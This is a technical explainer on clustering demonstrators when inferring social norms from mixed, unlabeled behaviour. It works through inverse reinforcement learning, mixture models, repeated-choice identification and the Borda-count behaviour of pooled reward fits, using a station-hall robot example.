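# Clustering Demonstrators When Learning Norms from Mixed Behavior

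## Learning norms from people who follow different ones

Norm learning is the task of inferring from people's behavior which standards of conduct they hold one another to, so that a robot or software agent can follow them. Many of these standards are unwritten. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a care home with such rules about where to walk in the common room, when someone may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. A new employee learns these rules by watching and by noticing who is reprimanded, and a care robot would have to learn them in much the same way.

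The simplest methods assume that everyone observed follows the same norm. This is often false in a public place, where one group may follow a norm that most other people there have never heard of. The learner then receives both groups' behavior mixed together, without labels. Clustering demonstrators means sorting the people, or the records of what they did, into groups whose members seem to follow the same norm. Poor sorting can average away a small group's norm or mistake a few careless people for a group with its own norm.

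### From behavior to a reward function

A demonstrator is any person or agent whose behavior the system learns from. What the system receives is a set of traces. A trace is one recorded run of behavior, a sequence of situations with the action that the demonstrator took in each (papers in the field mostly write "trajectory"). To get from traces to norms, the system needs a link between what people do and what they care about, and the usual link is a reward function: a rule that scores situations and actions, on the assumption that the demonstrator tries to score highly. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, use a common form, a weighted sum of features:

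r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Each feature φ is an observable fact, such as whether a step lands in a puddle, and its weight θ sets how much that fact counts for or against the action.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that scores well. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate IRL on a grid of 25 cells, some of which contain puddles. One demonstrator walks from start to goal by a shortest path that touches no puddle. The reward weights that make this path most probable give the goal a high reward and puddles a lower reward than bare ground. The grid has many shortest paths, so a demonstrator who did not mind puddles could have avoided them by chance, but would quite likely have stepped in one.

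The method also works on problems much larger than toy grids. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports training on 110 million routes that users had driven or ridden. Compared with travel times with hand-tuned penalties, the learned reward functions raised the share of routes that exactly matched the traveler's own by 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers.

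Behavior alone never fully determines the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treats this as the key difficulty, because many reward functions fit the same behavior, and one that scores everything zero fits any behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how the environment works, one can recover the reward only up to a term that depends on a freely chosen function of the situation. Every IRL method therefore adds its own assumptions, for instance about which features matter or what counts as zero reward.

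### The noisy-choice model

People dawdle, take wrong turns and change their minds. If a model assumed that demonstrators always take the best action, one slip would be enough to rule out the true reward function. IRL therefore usually assumes noisy choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more probable but not certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a whole trace, which they treat as a choice from all the traces that the person could have produced:

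P(trace | r) = exp(β · r(trace)) / Σ exp(β · r(other))

The sum runs over every possible trace, including the chosen one. The number β measures how consistently people pick what scores well. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, a β of zero gives completely random choice, and as β grows without limit the choice becomes the best one every time. (Some papers use a "temperature" instead, which is high where β is low.)

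With only two options the formula reduces to the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r₁ − r₂)))

At β = 1, equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, an advantage of 2 gives 0.88 and an advantage of 4 gives 0.98. The system applies Bayes' rule to learn from a choice. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed trace under that function, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

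Two weaknesses of the model matter for norms. Jeon and colleagues point out that nobody observes the set of options a demonstrator had in mind, so the system may get it wrong. If a traveler never noticed a side corridor, the formula still counts it as an option the traveler rejected. The model also treats every departure from the best choice as random. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that people often err in the same direction. In their example, people read that Linda was a student activist and then say which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and a feminist. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. More data does not cancel an error that most people share, so the system learns it as a preference. The logistic form remains the standard starting point,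 and Horter and colleagues keep it but adjust β for each judgment.

### What makes a regularity a norm

A reward function can hold any liking or dislike. A norm is narrower: a standard of conduct that people in a group follow and expect one another to follow. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, gives the account of norms that suits this task best, because it separates them from other causes of the same behavior. Her formal definition comes in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members know that the rule exists and applies to a kind of situation, and prefer to conform on two conditions:

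- they believe that enough others conform (empirical expectations);
- they believe that enough others expect them to conform, and may perhaps sanction them if they do not (normative expectations).

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests partly conflict but all could gain from cooperating. Conforming then means giving up some personal advantage, and people do so because of what they expect of others.

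This conditional preference distinguishes a norm from a habit. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, so brushing is a habit rather than a norm, even if a whole country does it. But she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Conditional preference also distinguishes a norm from a private preference. Someone who walks along the window side of a hall because the light is pleasant would keep doing so if everyone else stopped, whereas a person following a norm might not.

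A rule can also be a norm for one group and mean nothing to another, even when both groups use the same building.

Traces show little of this. When a norm forbids an act, that act is mostly absent from the record, but it may be absent for other reasons. People can even act to prevent a norm from applying to them. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers close to starvation, who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and create a debt. A norm of reciprocity explains why they worked at night, but a record of the repairs would show no act of reciprocity.

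Other people's reactions provide some of the missing information. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) imagine a visitor in a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry a tray across the room to the return point. The diner may like returning trays, or a norm may require it. A second diner leaves a tray on the table, which makes the norm less likely, but then a third scolds the second, which makes it more likely again. Tan and Ong propose that people distinguish norms from desires by treating norms as constraints that everyone in a setting shares, and desires as belonging to individuals.

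Sanctions are central to Li and colleagues' definition of a norm. In their simulated communities, an agent is physically able to break the norm, but doing so publicly marks it with a red X. The shortest path in every test episode breaks the norm. The best language model they tested finished its task without a violation in only 55.3% of episodes. The models could sometimes correct themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from watching other agents comply or be sanctioned.

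Each of these communities has a single norm, so the test doesn't cover communities with several norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) does list that case among its research questions, which include whether a learner can detect sub-communities and distinguish an individual's norms from a society's.

An IRL system usually represents a norm as a penalty in the reward function, or as a state that demonstrators treat as forbidden. This is convenient but leaves out most of Bicchieri's definition. A penalty on walking through part of a room affects a path in the same way whether it represents a norm or a private dislike of crowds.

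### Latent types and mixtures

Suppose that demonstrators do follow different norms. The usual way to describe them assumes a small number of latent types, unobserved categories whose members share a reward function or norm. A mixture model then says that each trace comes from one of K types, each with a share ρ of the population:

P(trace) = ρ₁ · P(trace | r₁) + … + ρ_K · P(trace | r_K)

The shares add up to one, and each term on the right is the noisy-choice formula with that type's own reward function. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues motivate the model with the example of a train station, where travelers buy tickets and go to their trains while people meeting someone wait where others can see them. They fit the model by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating which type produced each trace and refitting each type's rewards. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric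 Environments* (2026) calls this formulation foundational, and later methods vary it, some by inferring the number of types from the data.

The 2011 model assigns a type to each trace rather than to each person, so a driver who goes carefully to the store one day and rushes to a meeting the next can have a different type each day. But people usually keep the same norms from one day to the next, so a system that knows which traces come from the same person should use that knowledge.

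Types can differ in how randomly they act as well as in what they want. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) describes three shoppers who enter a mall. One walks straight to an electronics store and another to a clothing store. The third is heading for the same electronics store as the first but keeps turning into side corridors. A mixture that assumes the same β for everyone can misclassify the third shopper's wandering as a different preference. *TRAIL-IRL* therefore gives each trace two hidden labels, one for its reward function and one for its degree of randomness.

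Once the traces are in, there are three ways to act on them.

**One pooled norm.** The system fits a single reward function to all traces, as if one demonstrator had produced them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) learned what they call the "collective utility function" of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the rest. Pooling is a sensible simplification for people doing the same job on the same streets, but it is harder to defend where people disagree about what is right. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* about language models, which developers commonly tune with a single reward function fitted to many people's judgments. This method treats conflicting judgments as noisy measurements of one truth, so it resolves the conflict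 in a way that nobody chose.

**Separate norms.** The system fits a reward function for each group or person and follows the one that applies. The Google Maps system fits one for each region, and each predicts routes less well outside its own region. Those groups can be read off the map, but a system that learns norms often has to infer them.

**A distribution over norms.** The system keeps several candidate norms, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes more behavior. In Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' version, the system computes how probable each type is given a new trace, averages the types' reward functions weighted by those probabilities, and plans for the average. Because the averaging comes only at the last step, the probabilities preserve the uncertainty between, say, no penalty and a large one, which a single moderate penalty would hide.

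### A robot in a station hall

To illustrate these choices, suppose a delivery robot has to carry parcels across the hall of a railway station, and it learns how to cross from the traces of 100 people who each crossed once. The shortest path runs through an area where some people pray, and a detour around it reduces the reward by 2. Eighty of the people put no penalty on crossing the area, while the other 20 put a penalty of 6 on it. Those 20 follow a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because they keep out on the expectation that others in their group will keep out and the belief that those others expect the same of them.

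Each person has two options. The detour scores −2, and the short path scores minus the person's penalty. With β at 1, the two-option formula gives

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − 2)))

| | People | Penalty | Chance of a detour | Expected detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80 | 0 | 0.12 | 9.5 |
| Minority | 20 | 6 | 0.98 | 19.6 |
| Everyone | 100 | – | 0.29 | 29.2 |

The overall figure comes from the mixture formula, 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.98 ≈ 0.29. The robot has no access to the first two rows. It receives about 29 detours and 71 straight crossings, and about a third of the detours come from people who put no penalty on the area.

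The robot's designers would first want to know whether the detours reflect a norm or have a more ordinary cause, such as people not knowing the short way. If they fit one penalty to all 100 traces, how large is it, and would a robot that acted on it walk through the people praying? Can they recover the two penalties and the 80–20 split without labels, and how would they know to stop at two types? They also need to separate the rules that everyone in the hall follows from the different places people are heading. They then have to decide whether the robot should take the same route whoever is present or change its route according to whose norm seems to apply. Finally, they need to know how few people can hold a norm before the robot misses it, and how many careless or dishonest walkers it would take to hide a real norm or fake one.

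## Finding out what the differences between demonstrators mean

The designers of the station robot need to know what caused the 29 detours before they fit a norm to them. The robot will waste time if it copies people who didn't know the short way, and it will walk through people praying if it treats deliberate detours as noise.

The same question comes up when researchers pay annotators to label or compare text. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement among annotators noise if it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, and signal if the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can remove noise, but researchers should keep signal and analyze it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 100 disagreements from each of two datasets in which annotators compared language models'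 answers. Errors were one of four broad causes, along with questions with several valid readings, differences in taste, and refusals to answer.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. Even an ambiguous sentence can produce systematic variation, because members of different groups may each read it in their own consistent way. Differences in behavior can also be systematic and still have nothing to do with a norm.

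### Six reasons why traces differ

| Source of the difference | Why someone in the hall takes the detour | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Their group keeps out of the prayer area | See how they react when a member of the group crosses, and ask what they expect of one another |
| Goal | They want to stop at a kiosk on the far side | Compare only people with the same start and destination |
| Skill | They misjudge distances or lose their way | Look for wandering where no norm could apply, and for shorter routes after practice |
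| Belief | They think the short way is closed | Put up a sign and see whether the detours stop |
| Role or situation | They are pushing a luggage cart, or a service is under way | Compare the same people with and without the cart, or at different hours |
| Change within the person | They were strolling, and then heard the last call for their train | Look for a point in the trace after which the choices follow a different pattern |

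Differences in skill are the easiest to tell from a norm, because a clumsy walker's mistakes are spread over the whole hall. Estimating each demonstrator's skill requires a separate model. A false belief is harder to tell from a norm, because someone who wrongly thinks the short way is closed takes the same detour every morning, as someone following a norm would, until a sign corrects the belief.

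Roles complicate comparisons between demonstrators because a norm can depend on a person's role. If cleaners may enter the prayer area and travelers may not, the two groups behave differently under a single norm that both accept. The situation also includes who is watching, since some people hide in public that they follow a norm.

For goals, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, turn the comparison into an algorithm. It assumes that the observer knows the plans available to everyone and their ordinary costs, such as which roads have potholes. For each observed run, it takes these steps:

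1. Infer from the actions which goal the agent was pursuing.
2. Generate the other plans that lead from the same start to the same goal.
3. List the states that those plans pass through and the observed plan does not. These are candidate prohibitions.
4. Strike from the list any state that some agent did enter while pursuing that kind of goal.

In their example, a norm forbids travelers to change planes in London. Someone flying from Aberdeen to Paris could connect there but goes another way. If travelers between other cities also avoid London when connecting there would have been convenient, the prohibition stays on the list. The prohibition applies only to the task of traveling, so being in London for another reason doesn't break it.

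The basic algorithm assumes that nobody breaks a norm, so it is unsuitable for a mixed population. If one person from the majority walked through the prayer area, the algorithm would remove the prohibition from the list. Oren and Meneguzzi extend the method to tolerate violations, but it still looks for the norms of one society. It could therefore treat a norm that 20 people keep and 80 have never heard of as a norm that most people break.

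### When one demonstrator switches

Many methods for learning several reward functions sort whole traces, assuming that a demonstrator wants the same thing throughout. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, study demonstrators whose goals change during a trace. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, gives each step a hidden intention, and each intention its own reward function. A table of switching probabilities gives the chance that the demonstrator keeps the current intention at the next step or changes to another. The method fits the reward functions and switching probabilities by EM, estimating the probability of each intention at every step rather than once for the whole trace.

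They first tested the method on a simulated walker in a grid of 25 cells. The walker sets out for the far corner, but each time it hits a barrier it may give up and head back to the start. When allowed two intentions, the method identified when the walker gave up and predicted its movements almost as well as the true model did. When allowed only one, it learned a blend of going on and going back.

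Real mice behaved similarly. Ten mice on restricted water explored a dark labyrinth of 127 junctions and dead ends for seven hours. A model with two intentions gave the best balance between fit and complexity. Mice went straight to the water under one intention and back to the entrance under the other, and Zhu and colleagues labeled these "thirsty" and "tired". Mice usually began thirsty, then became tired and seldom switched back. A program that sorted them into a thirsty group and a tired group would have been wrong about all of them, because each mouse was thirsty at some times and tired at others.

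In another experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse had learned which one, the researchers moved the water to the other. The method found three states. In one, the mice stayed with a spout if it had just given water and switched if it had not, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. In the other two, they chose correctly 64% and 56% of the time. The number of states is partly a matter of judgment, because two fit about equally well. Zhu and colleagues preferred three because they were easier to interpret biologically.

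A model of norms should be more cautious about switching than a model of thirst. If a person can adopt a new norm at any step, the model can explain almost any path by adding switches. Since a person's norm rarely changes, it makes more sense to hold it fixed and let the aim vary from step to step. The model then treats the traveler who hears the last call and cuts across the prayer area as someone in a hurry, who either has no norm against crossing it or has one too weak to outweigh missing the train. Other trips by the same person can help determine which.

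### What single anonymous choices leave open

If some people still take the detour after the designers have ruled out different destinations, false beliefs and the other explanations, everyone may still be alike but inconsistent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly what a record of choices can establish about this possibility. The paper is about annotators who choose between two responses, but the mathematics applies to any repeated choice between two options.

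Each person has a stable hidden type Z. An answer counts as +1 for one option, −1 for the other and 0 if the person has no strict preference, perhaps because the options are tied or hard to compare. Let m(Z) be the average answer that a person of type Z would give if asked many times. Three quantities then describe the population:

- μ, the average direction of preference, is the mean of m(Z) over all people;
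- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m(Z) between people;
- α, the non-binary share, is the proportion of answers that are 0.

Now force everyone to pick an option, once and anonymously. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference toss a fair coin, so that

P(+1) = (1 + μ) / 2

The record therefore determines μ and nothing else. Any values of τ and α that satisfy two inequalities fit it equally well:

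α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

An even split, with μ = 0, leaves the most room. It could come from any of three very different worlds.

| World behind a 50:50 split | τ | α | Same answer when asked again | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alike and chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick one option, half the other | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

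The system should respond differently in each world. If the variation is random, the system can average it out. If the split is lasting, it should consider treating the two halves differently. If nobody has a preference, it should ask a better question or leave the matter alone. Collecting more anonymous choices doesn't help it tell which world it is in, because all three produce the same record at any sample size. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test for telling two such worlds apart from this record alone must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

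Assuming a fair coin is generous, because people with no preference may lean toward one option. The average in the record then becomes μ + cα, where c measures the lean and runs from −1 to +1, and even μ is uncertain. In the station hall, people with no view would probably take the short path by default. The same 29 detours could come from a hall where 42 people have no view and go straight, 29 want to avoid the area, and 29 want to cross it. The record would look like a clear majority for crossing, even though the people who care are evenly split.

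### What repeated choices add

The remedy for the confusion between noise and lasting difference is to see the same person make the same choice twice. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two answers. Once the person's type is fixed, the answers are independent and each has the mean m(Z), so their product has the mean m(Z)². Averaging over people and subtracting μ² gives the covariance:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[m(Z)²] − μ² = τ

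Random inconsistency drops out, because one person's slips on two occasions are unrelated. Only the stable part of the difference makes the answers move together. The same fact has a form that is easier to use. If D_diff is how often two different people disagree and D_same is how often one person gives two different answers, then

D_diff − D_same = τ / 2

In the station hall, a detour counts as +1 and a straight crossing as −1. At the detour rates worked out earlier, two different people choose different routes 41% of the time (2 × 0.29 × 0.71). The probability that one person changes route between two trips is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.21 for a member of the majority and 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.035 for a member of the minority (using unrounded rates). Weighted by the 80–20 split, the same person takes different routes on two trips 17.5% of the time. The gap between the two percentages is 0.238, and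 with the ±1 coding the persistent disagreement is twice that, or 0.476.

Data with only one anonymous trip per person could not show this. All of the following halls produce 29% detours, and only the last column distinguishes them.

| Hall | Detours | Two people differ | Same person differs on two trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone detours 29% of the time | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| 80 people detour 12% of the time, 20 people 98% | 29% | 41% | 17.5% |
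| 29 people always detour, 71 never do | 29% | 41% | 0% |

Two trips still aren't enough to identify the 80–20 split. A hall where 70% of people detour 7% of the time and 30% detour 82% of the time would give the same three percentages as the middle row. If there are only two types, a third trip distinguishes the two halls, because 19.1% of people detour on all three trips in the 80–20 hall and 16.5% do in the 70–30 hall. Detecting such a small difference takes many people. Showing that people differ persistently takes much less data than finding out how many belong to each group.

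Repeated trips can mislead if their errors are related. A traveler who crosses twice within ten minutes, with the same heavy suitcase and the same blocked aisle, will tend to repeat the route for reasons unrelated to type, and τ will come out too high. If one trip falls during a service and the other at midnight, a person who always follows the norm may seem inconsistent, and τ will come out too low. The trips should be far enough apart for temporary circumstances to change, but similar in anything that might affect the norm.

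### How many observations this takes

Saravanan and colleagues turn the analysis into a decision rule with two thresholds. If α is above its threshold, the system asks for more information. If α is low and τ is above its threshold, it personalizes, and if both are low it treats the variation as noise. Let Γ be the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, Q the number of different choices under study and δ the acceptable chance of any mistake. These sample sizes for each choice are enough:

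- repeated pairs: (32 / Γ²) · ln(6Q / δ)
- single forced choices: (128 / Γ²) · ln(6Q / δ)
- answers with abstention allowed: (2 / Γ²) · ln(6Q / δ)

Suppose both thresholds are 0.15, the value in their simulations. Everyone in the station hall has a preference, so α is 0 and Γ is 0.15. For one choice and a 5% chance of error, the formulas require about 6,800 repeated pairs, 27,200 single trips and 430 answers with abstention allowed, and few stations would run such a study to place one robot.

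These guarantees cover the worst case, and the hall is far from it. With 100 people who cross twice and another 100 who cross once, the standard error of τ is about 0.11, so an estimate near 0.476 would be more than four standard errors above zero. The simple estimate is also slightly low, by (1 − μ²) divided by the number of single trips, which is less than 0.01 here. The simulations also suggest that less data than the guarantees require can be enough. With 512 single choices and at most 64 repeats and 64 abstention-enabled answers per question, the rule reliably picked the right response when it had all three kinds of data. With single choices alone, it did little better than guessing. These data were synthetic and matched the model's assumptions, so learning from real traces will probably take more data.

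This drawback matters most for small groups. If only 2 people in 100 had the norm, τ would fall to about 0.06, below the threshold of 0.15, and the rule would classify their detours as noise no matter how much data it had. The choice of threshold therefore also determines how small a group can be before the system ignores it.

### What abstentions add

Repeating a question cannot distinguish a person who chooses at random from one who has no preference and tosses a coin because the form requires an answer. Both give unrelated answers on the two occasions. An option to abstain separates them, and α is then the share of people who take it.

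People walking across a hall have no such option, so the designers have to create one. They could ask some travelers which way the robot should go and accept "no view" as an answer, or note who stops at the fork and then follows the person in front. A single button for all abstentions would not separate travelers who find the routes equally good from those who cannot compare them. Saravanan and colleagues show that offering "equally good" and "cannot compare" as separate answers recovers the share of each. The difference matters for norms because a traveler who finds both routes equally good will accept either, but one who cannot weigh a delay against an offense to worshippers may object to a robot that treats the routes as interchangeable.

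Asking people repeatedly and letting them abstain also shows whether the same people abstain each time and whether those people otherwise lean in a particular direction. If the travelers who keep saying "no view" are mostly those who take the detour, they may be abstaining out of politeness.

Even complete data of this kind is not enough to identify a norm. Saravanan and colleagues point out that τ measures any stable difference between people, including a lasting difference in how they understand the task. Someone who has misread the station map for years adds to τ as much as someone with a religious norm does. Repeats rule out noise, but the checks in the table of causes are needed to distinguish norms from other stable differences.

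### Two options or three

Anonymous data may still be informative if the choices are richer. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) ask when one can recover the whole distribution of preferences in a population. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights vary from person to person, and that everyone follows the noisy-choice model.

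If each person makes only one choice between two options, the distribution of weights is not identifiable, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half the population has the weights β (here a list of feature weights, not the consistency parameter of the noisy-choice model) and the other half has the opposite weights, −β. If one half chooses an option with probability p, the other half chooses it with probability 1 − p, so every comparison comes out at 50%. A population with a different pair of opposite weights, or one that is indifferent between the options, would give the same result.

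Offering three options distinguishes people with opposing preferences from people with none. For example, a hall might have left, middle and right lanes, where half the people strongly prefer to be as far left as possible and the other half as far right as possible, with a reward difference of 3 between neighboring lanes. Offered any two lanes, the crowd splits evenly, as it would if nobody had a preference. Offered all three, about 48% take the left lane, 48% the right and only 5% the middle, whereas people with no preference would use each lane a third of the time.

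The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from work in econometrics by Jeremy Fox and others, needs only one choice per person from three or more options. But it has conditions:

- the features of the options vary enough, in every direction and around zero;
- people's weights are unrelated to the options they happen to face;
- the distribution of weights does not have extremely heavy tails.

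The condition about weights and options is the most likely to fail in a station. If worshippers come mainly when the area is busy, their norm is correlated with the situations in which the robot observes them. The result also assumes a linear reward and unlimited data.

They simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice between phrases. For the opposed personalities, training on triples instead of pairs raised the fitted models' accuracy in predicting choices from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. As the theory predicted, a third option helped most when personalities were opposed, but accuracy remained below the 71% to 77% reached by models trained with the true group labels.

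The other approach is to observe each person making many different two-way choices. Chidambaram and colleagues show that these choices determine the person's weights if the comparisons vary enough, but the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features. Collecting that many is realistic for a hall described by five features, but not for a language model with thousands.

The station hall is also an easier case than the proof might suggest. The proof needs people with exactly opposite preferences, and the opposite of an ordinary traveler would enjoy longer walks. If everyone dislikes extra distance to the same known degree, changing the length of the detour can provide some of the information that a third option would. Suppose a barrier lengthens the detour, so that the reward lost by taking it rises from 2 to 4. With the 80–20 mixture, 19% of people would still take it. If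 everyone had one shared penalty that explained the original 29%, only 5% would. This comparison depends on knowing how noisy people's choices are, because a noisier population also responds less to a longer detour. Evidence from repeats doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is safer.

### What data to collect

Most of these distinctions have to be planned for, because no later analysis can recover them from a pile of unlabeled single trips. The designers of the robot should collect the following:

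- **Stable pseudonyms.** Each person needs a code that stays the same from one trip to the next and contains no name. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms that anonymous preferences are not enough even to learn the average reward across types, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also reports that a little information about annotators already improves the result. In this hall, a code attached to a habit of avoiding the prayer area could reveal someone's religion, so the designers should ask for consent and delete the codes once they have finished the analysis.
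- **Repeats.** A subset of people should face the same choice at least twice, on different days and in comparable conditions. Three trips are better if the designers want to estimate the size of each group. The subset has to include enough members of small groups, which a random sample of commuters may not.
- **Abstentions.** People should have a way to express no preference, with separate answers for "either is fine" and "I can't compare them". Where the system only watches, it should record hesitation and following.
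- **Context.** Each trace should come with the time, the start and destination, the length of the detour, any blocked paths or signs, the person's visible role, whether a service was under way and who else was nearby. It should also include other people's reactions, such as a frown at someone who cuts across the area.

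## What a single pooled norm learns

The designers of the station robot should fit a single pooled norm before they fit several. A pooled norm takes little compute, doesn't require pseudonyms or repeated trips, and provides a baseline that any more elaborate model has to beat. Many deployed systems use only a pooled norm, so it matters what they learn when the people who produced the traces disagree.

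### From 29 detours to a penalty of 1.11

Fitting a reward function means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitting error stops improving when, for each option, the share of comparisons the model expects it to win equals the share it does win. A pooled fit therefore reproduces the crowd's average choice rates, whatever mixture of people produced them.

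In the station hall, 29.2% of people take the detour, which costs them 2. The pooled penalty p has to give the same rate:

1 / (1 + exp(−(p − 2))) = 0.292, so p = 2 + ln(0.292 / 0.708) ≈ 1.11

Nobody in the hall holds the pooled penalty of 1.11, since 80 people have no penalty and the other 20 have one of 6. A robot that acts on the pooled norm walks through the people praying, because that penalty is less than the 2 it would lose on the detour. It does so on every trip, because a planner takes the better-scoring route rather than choosing each route as often as the crowd does.

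Averaging the true penalties would not help here, because the average is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is also below 2. The two methods start to give different results as the minority grows.

| Minority share | Detours | Pooled penalty | Average penalty | Robot using the pooled penalty | Robot using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 0.65 | 0.60 | crosses | crosses |
| 20% | 29% | 1.11 | 1.20 | crosses | crosses |
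| 40% | 46% | 1.86 | 2.40 | crosses | detours |
| 50% | 55% | 2.20 | 3.00 | detours | detours |

The pooled robot switches to the detour once half of all trips are detours, which happens when the minority's share reaches 44%. The average penalty for crossing reaches 2 when that share is 33%. Between 33% and 44%, the pooled robot crosses even though crossing is worse for people on average than a detour.

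The gap arises because, in the choice model, making a strong objection stronger barely changes behavior. A penalty of 6 already makes people take the detour 98% of the time, and no objection can push that above 100%. If the 20 people's penalty rose from 6 to 60, the average would rise from 1.2 to 12, but the pooled penalty would rise only from 1.11 to 1.13. Even if they would never cross, they would have to make up 43% of the hall before the pooled robot went around.

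*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a similar example with two responses from a language model. Nine people in ten slightly prefer the second response, scoring it 1 against 0.5 for the first, while the tenth finds it offensive and scores it −10. The first response has a clearly higher average reward, but the second wins 56% of comparisons, so the pooled fit ranks it higher. Trained models show the same weakness. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell to 0.42 when the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one.

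### Why two kinds of noisy chooser do not add up to one

If the detour is always the same length, some pooled penalty will match any share of detours, so the fit looks perfect. The poor fit appears when the length varies, for example, if staff move the barriers from day to day so that the detour adds 0, 2, 4 or 8 units to the route.

| Cost of the detour | Detours in the 80–20 hall | One penalty of 1.11, β = 1 | One penalty and one β, fitted to costs 2 and 4 |
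|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 75% | 42% |
| 2 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| 8 | 2% | 0.1% | 7% |

The real detour rate falls in two steps as the detour's cost rises. Most of the majority stop taking the detour as soon as the cost is considerable, while the minority keep taking it until the cost reaches about 6. Between the two steps, the rate levels off near 20%. A single noisy chooser follows one logistic curve, which falls only once, so no values of the penalty and β can fit both steps.

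The last column also shows the result of letting the fit adjust β, which measures how consistently people choose. The fit matches two of the rates exactly, with β at 0.28 and a penalty of −1.17. Taken literally, these values mean that people choose almost at random and mildly enjoy walking through the prayer area. Disagreement between people has been fitted as randomness in their choices, and the norm has the wrong sign.

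### Pooling ranks options by Borda count

With more than two options, pooling turns out to follow a known voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the learned reward function. Who made the choice is one example. They prove that a reward function fitted to comparisons with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option wins a comparison:

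BC(a) = (1 / |A|) · Σ P(a beats b)

The sum runs over all options b in the set A, and a comparison of an option with itself counts as a tie. The result follows because the win rates match and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. This assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly and a separate score for each option. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers end up using this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

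Borda count can fail to choose an option that would beat every other in a direct vote. Suppose the hall has a third route, along the edge of the prayer area. Sixty people rank the routes straight, edge, detour, and 40 rank them edge, detour, straight. The straight route beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. The edge route beats the detour every time and the straight route 40% of the time, for an average of 70%. Under the pooled norm, the robot therefore takes the edge route. This is fair to the minority, because nobody ranks that route last. As Halpern and colleagues put it, Borda count rewards breadth of acceptability over depth of support.

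The same tendency can favor an option that no group much wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the Borda result to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that tunes a language model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. In the paper's example, three groups of equal size score summaries by length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
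| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Although medium summaries have the lowest average reward, they have the highest win rate, so DPO ranks them first. The margin is tiny, but a system that always picks the top option would write only medium summaries.

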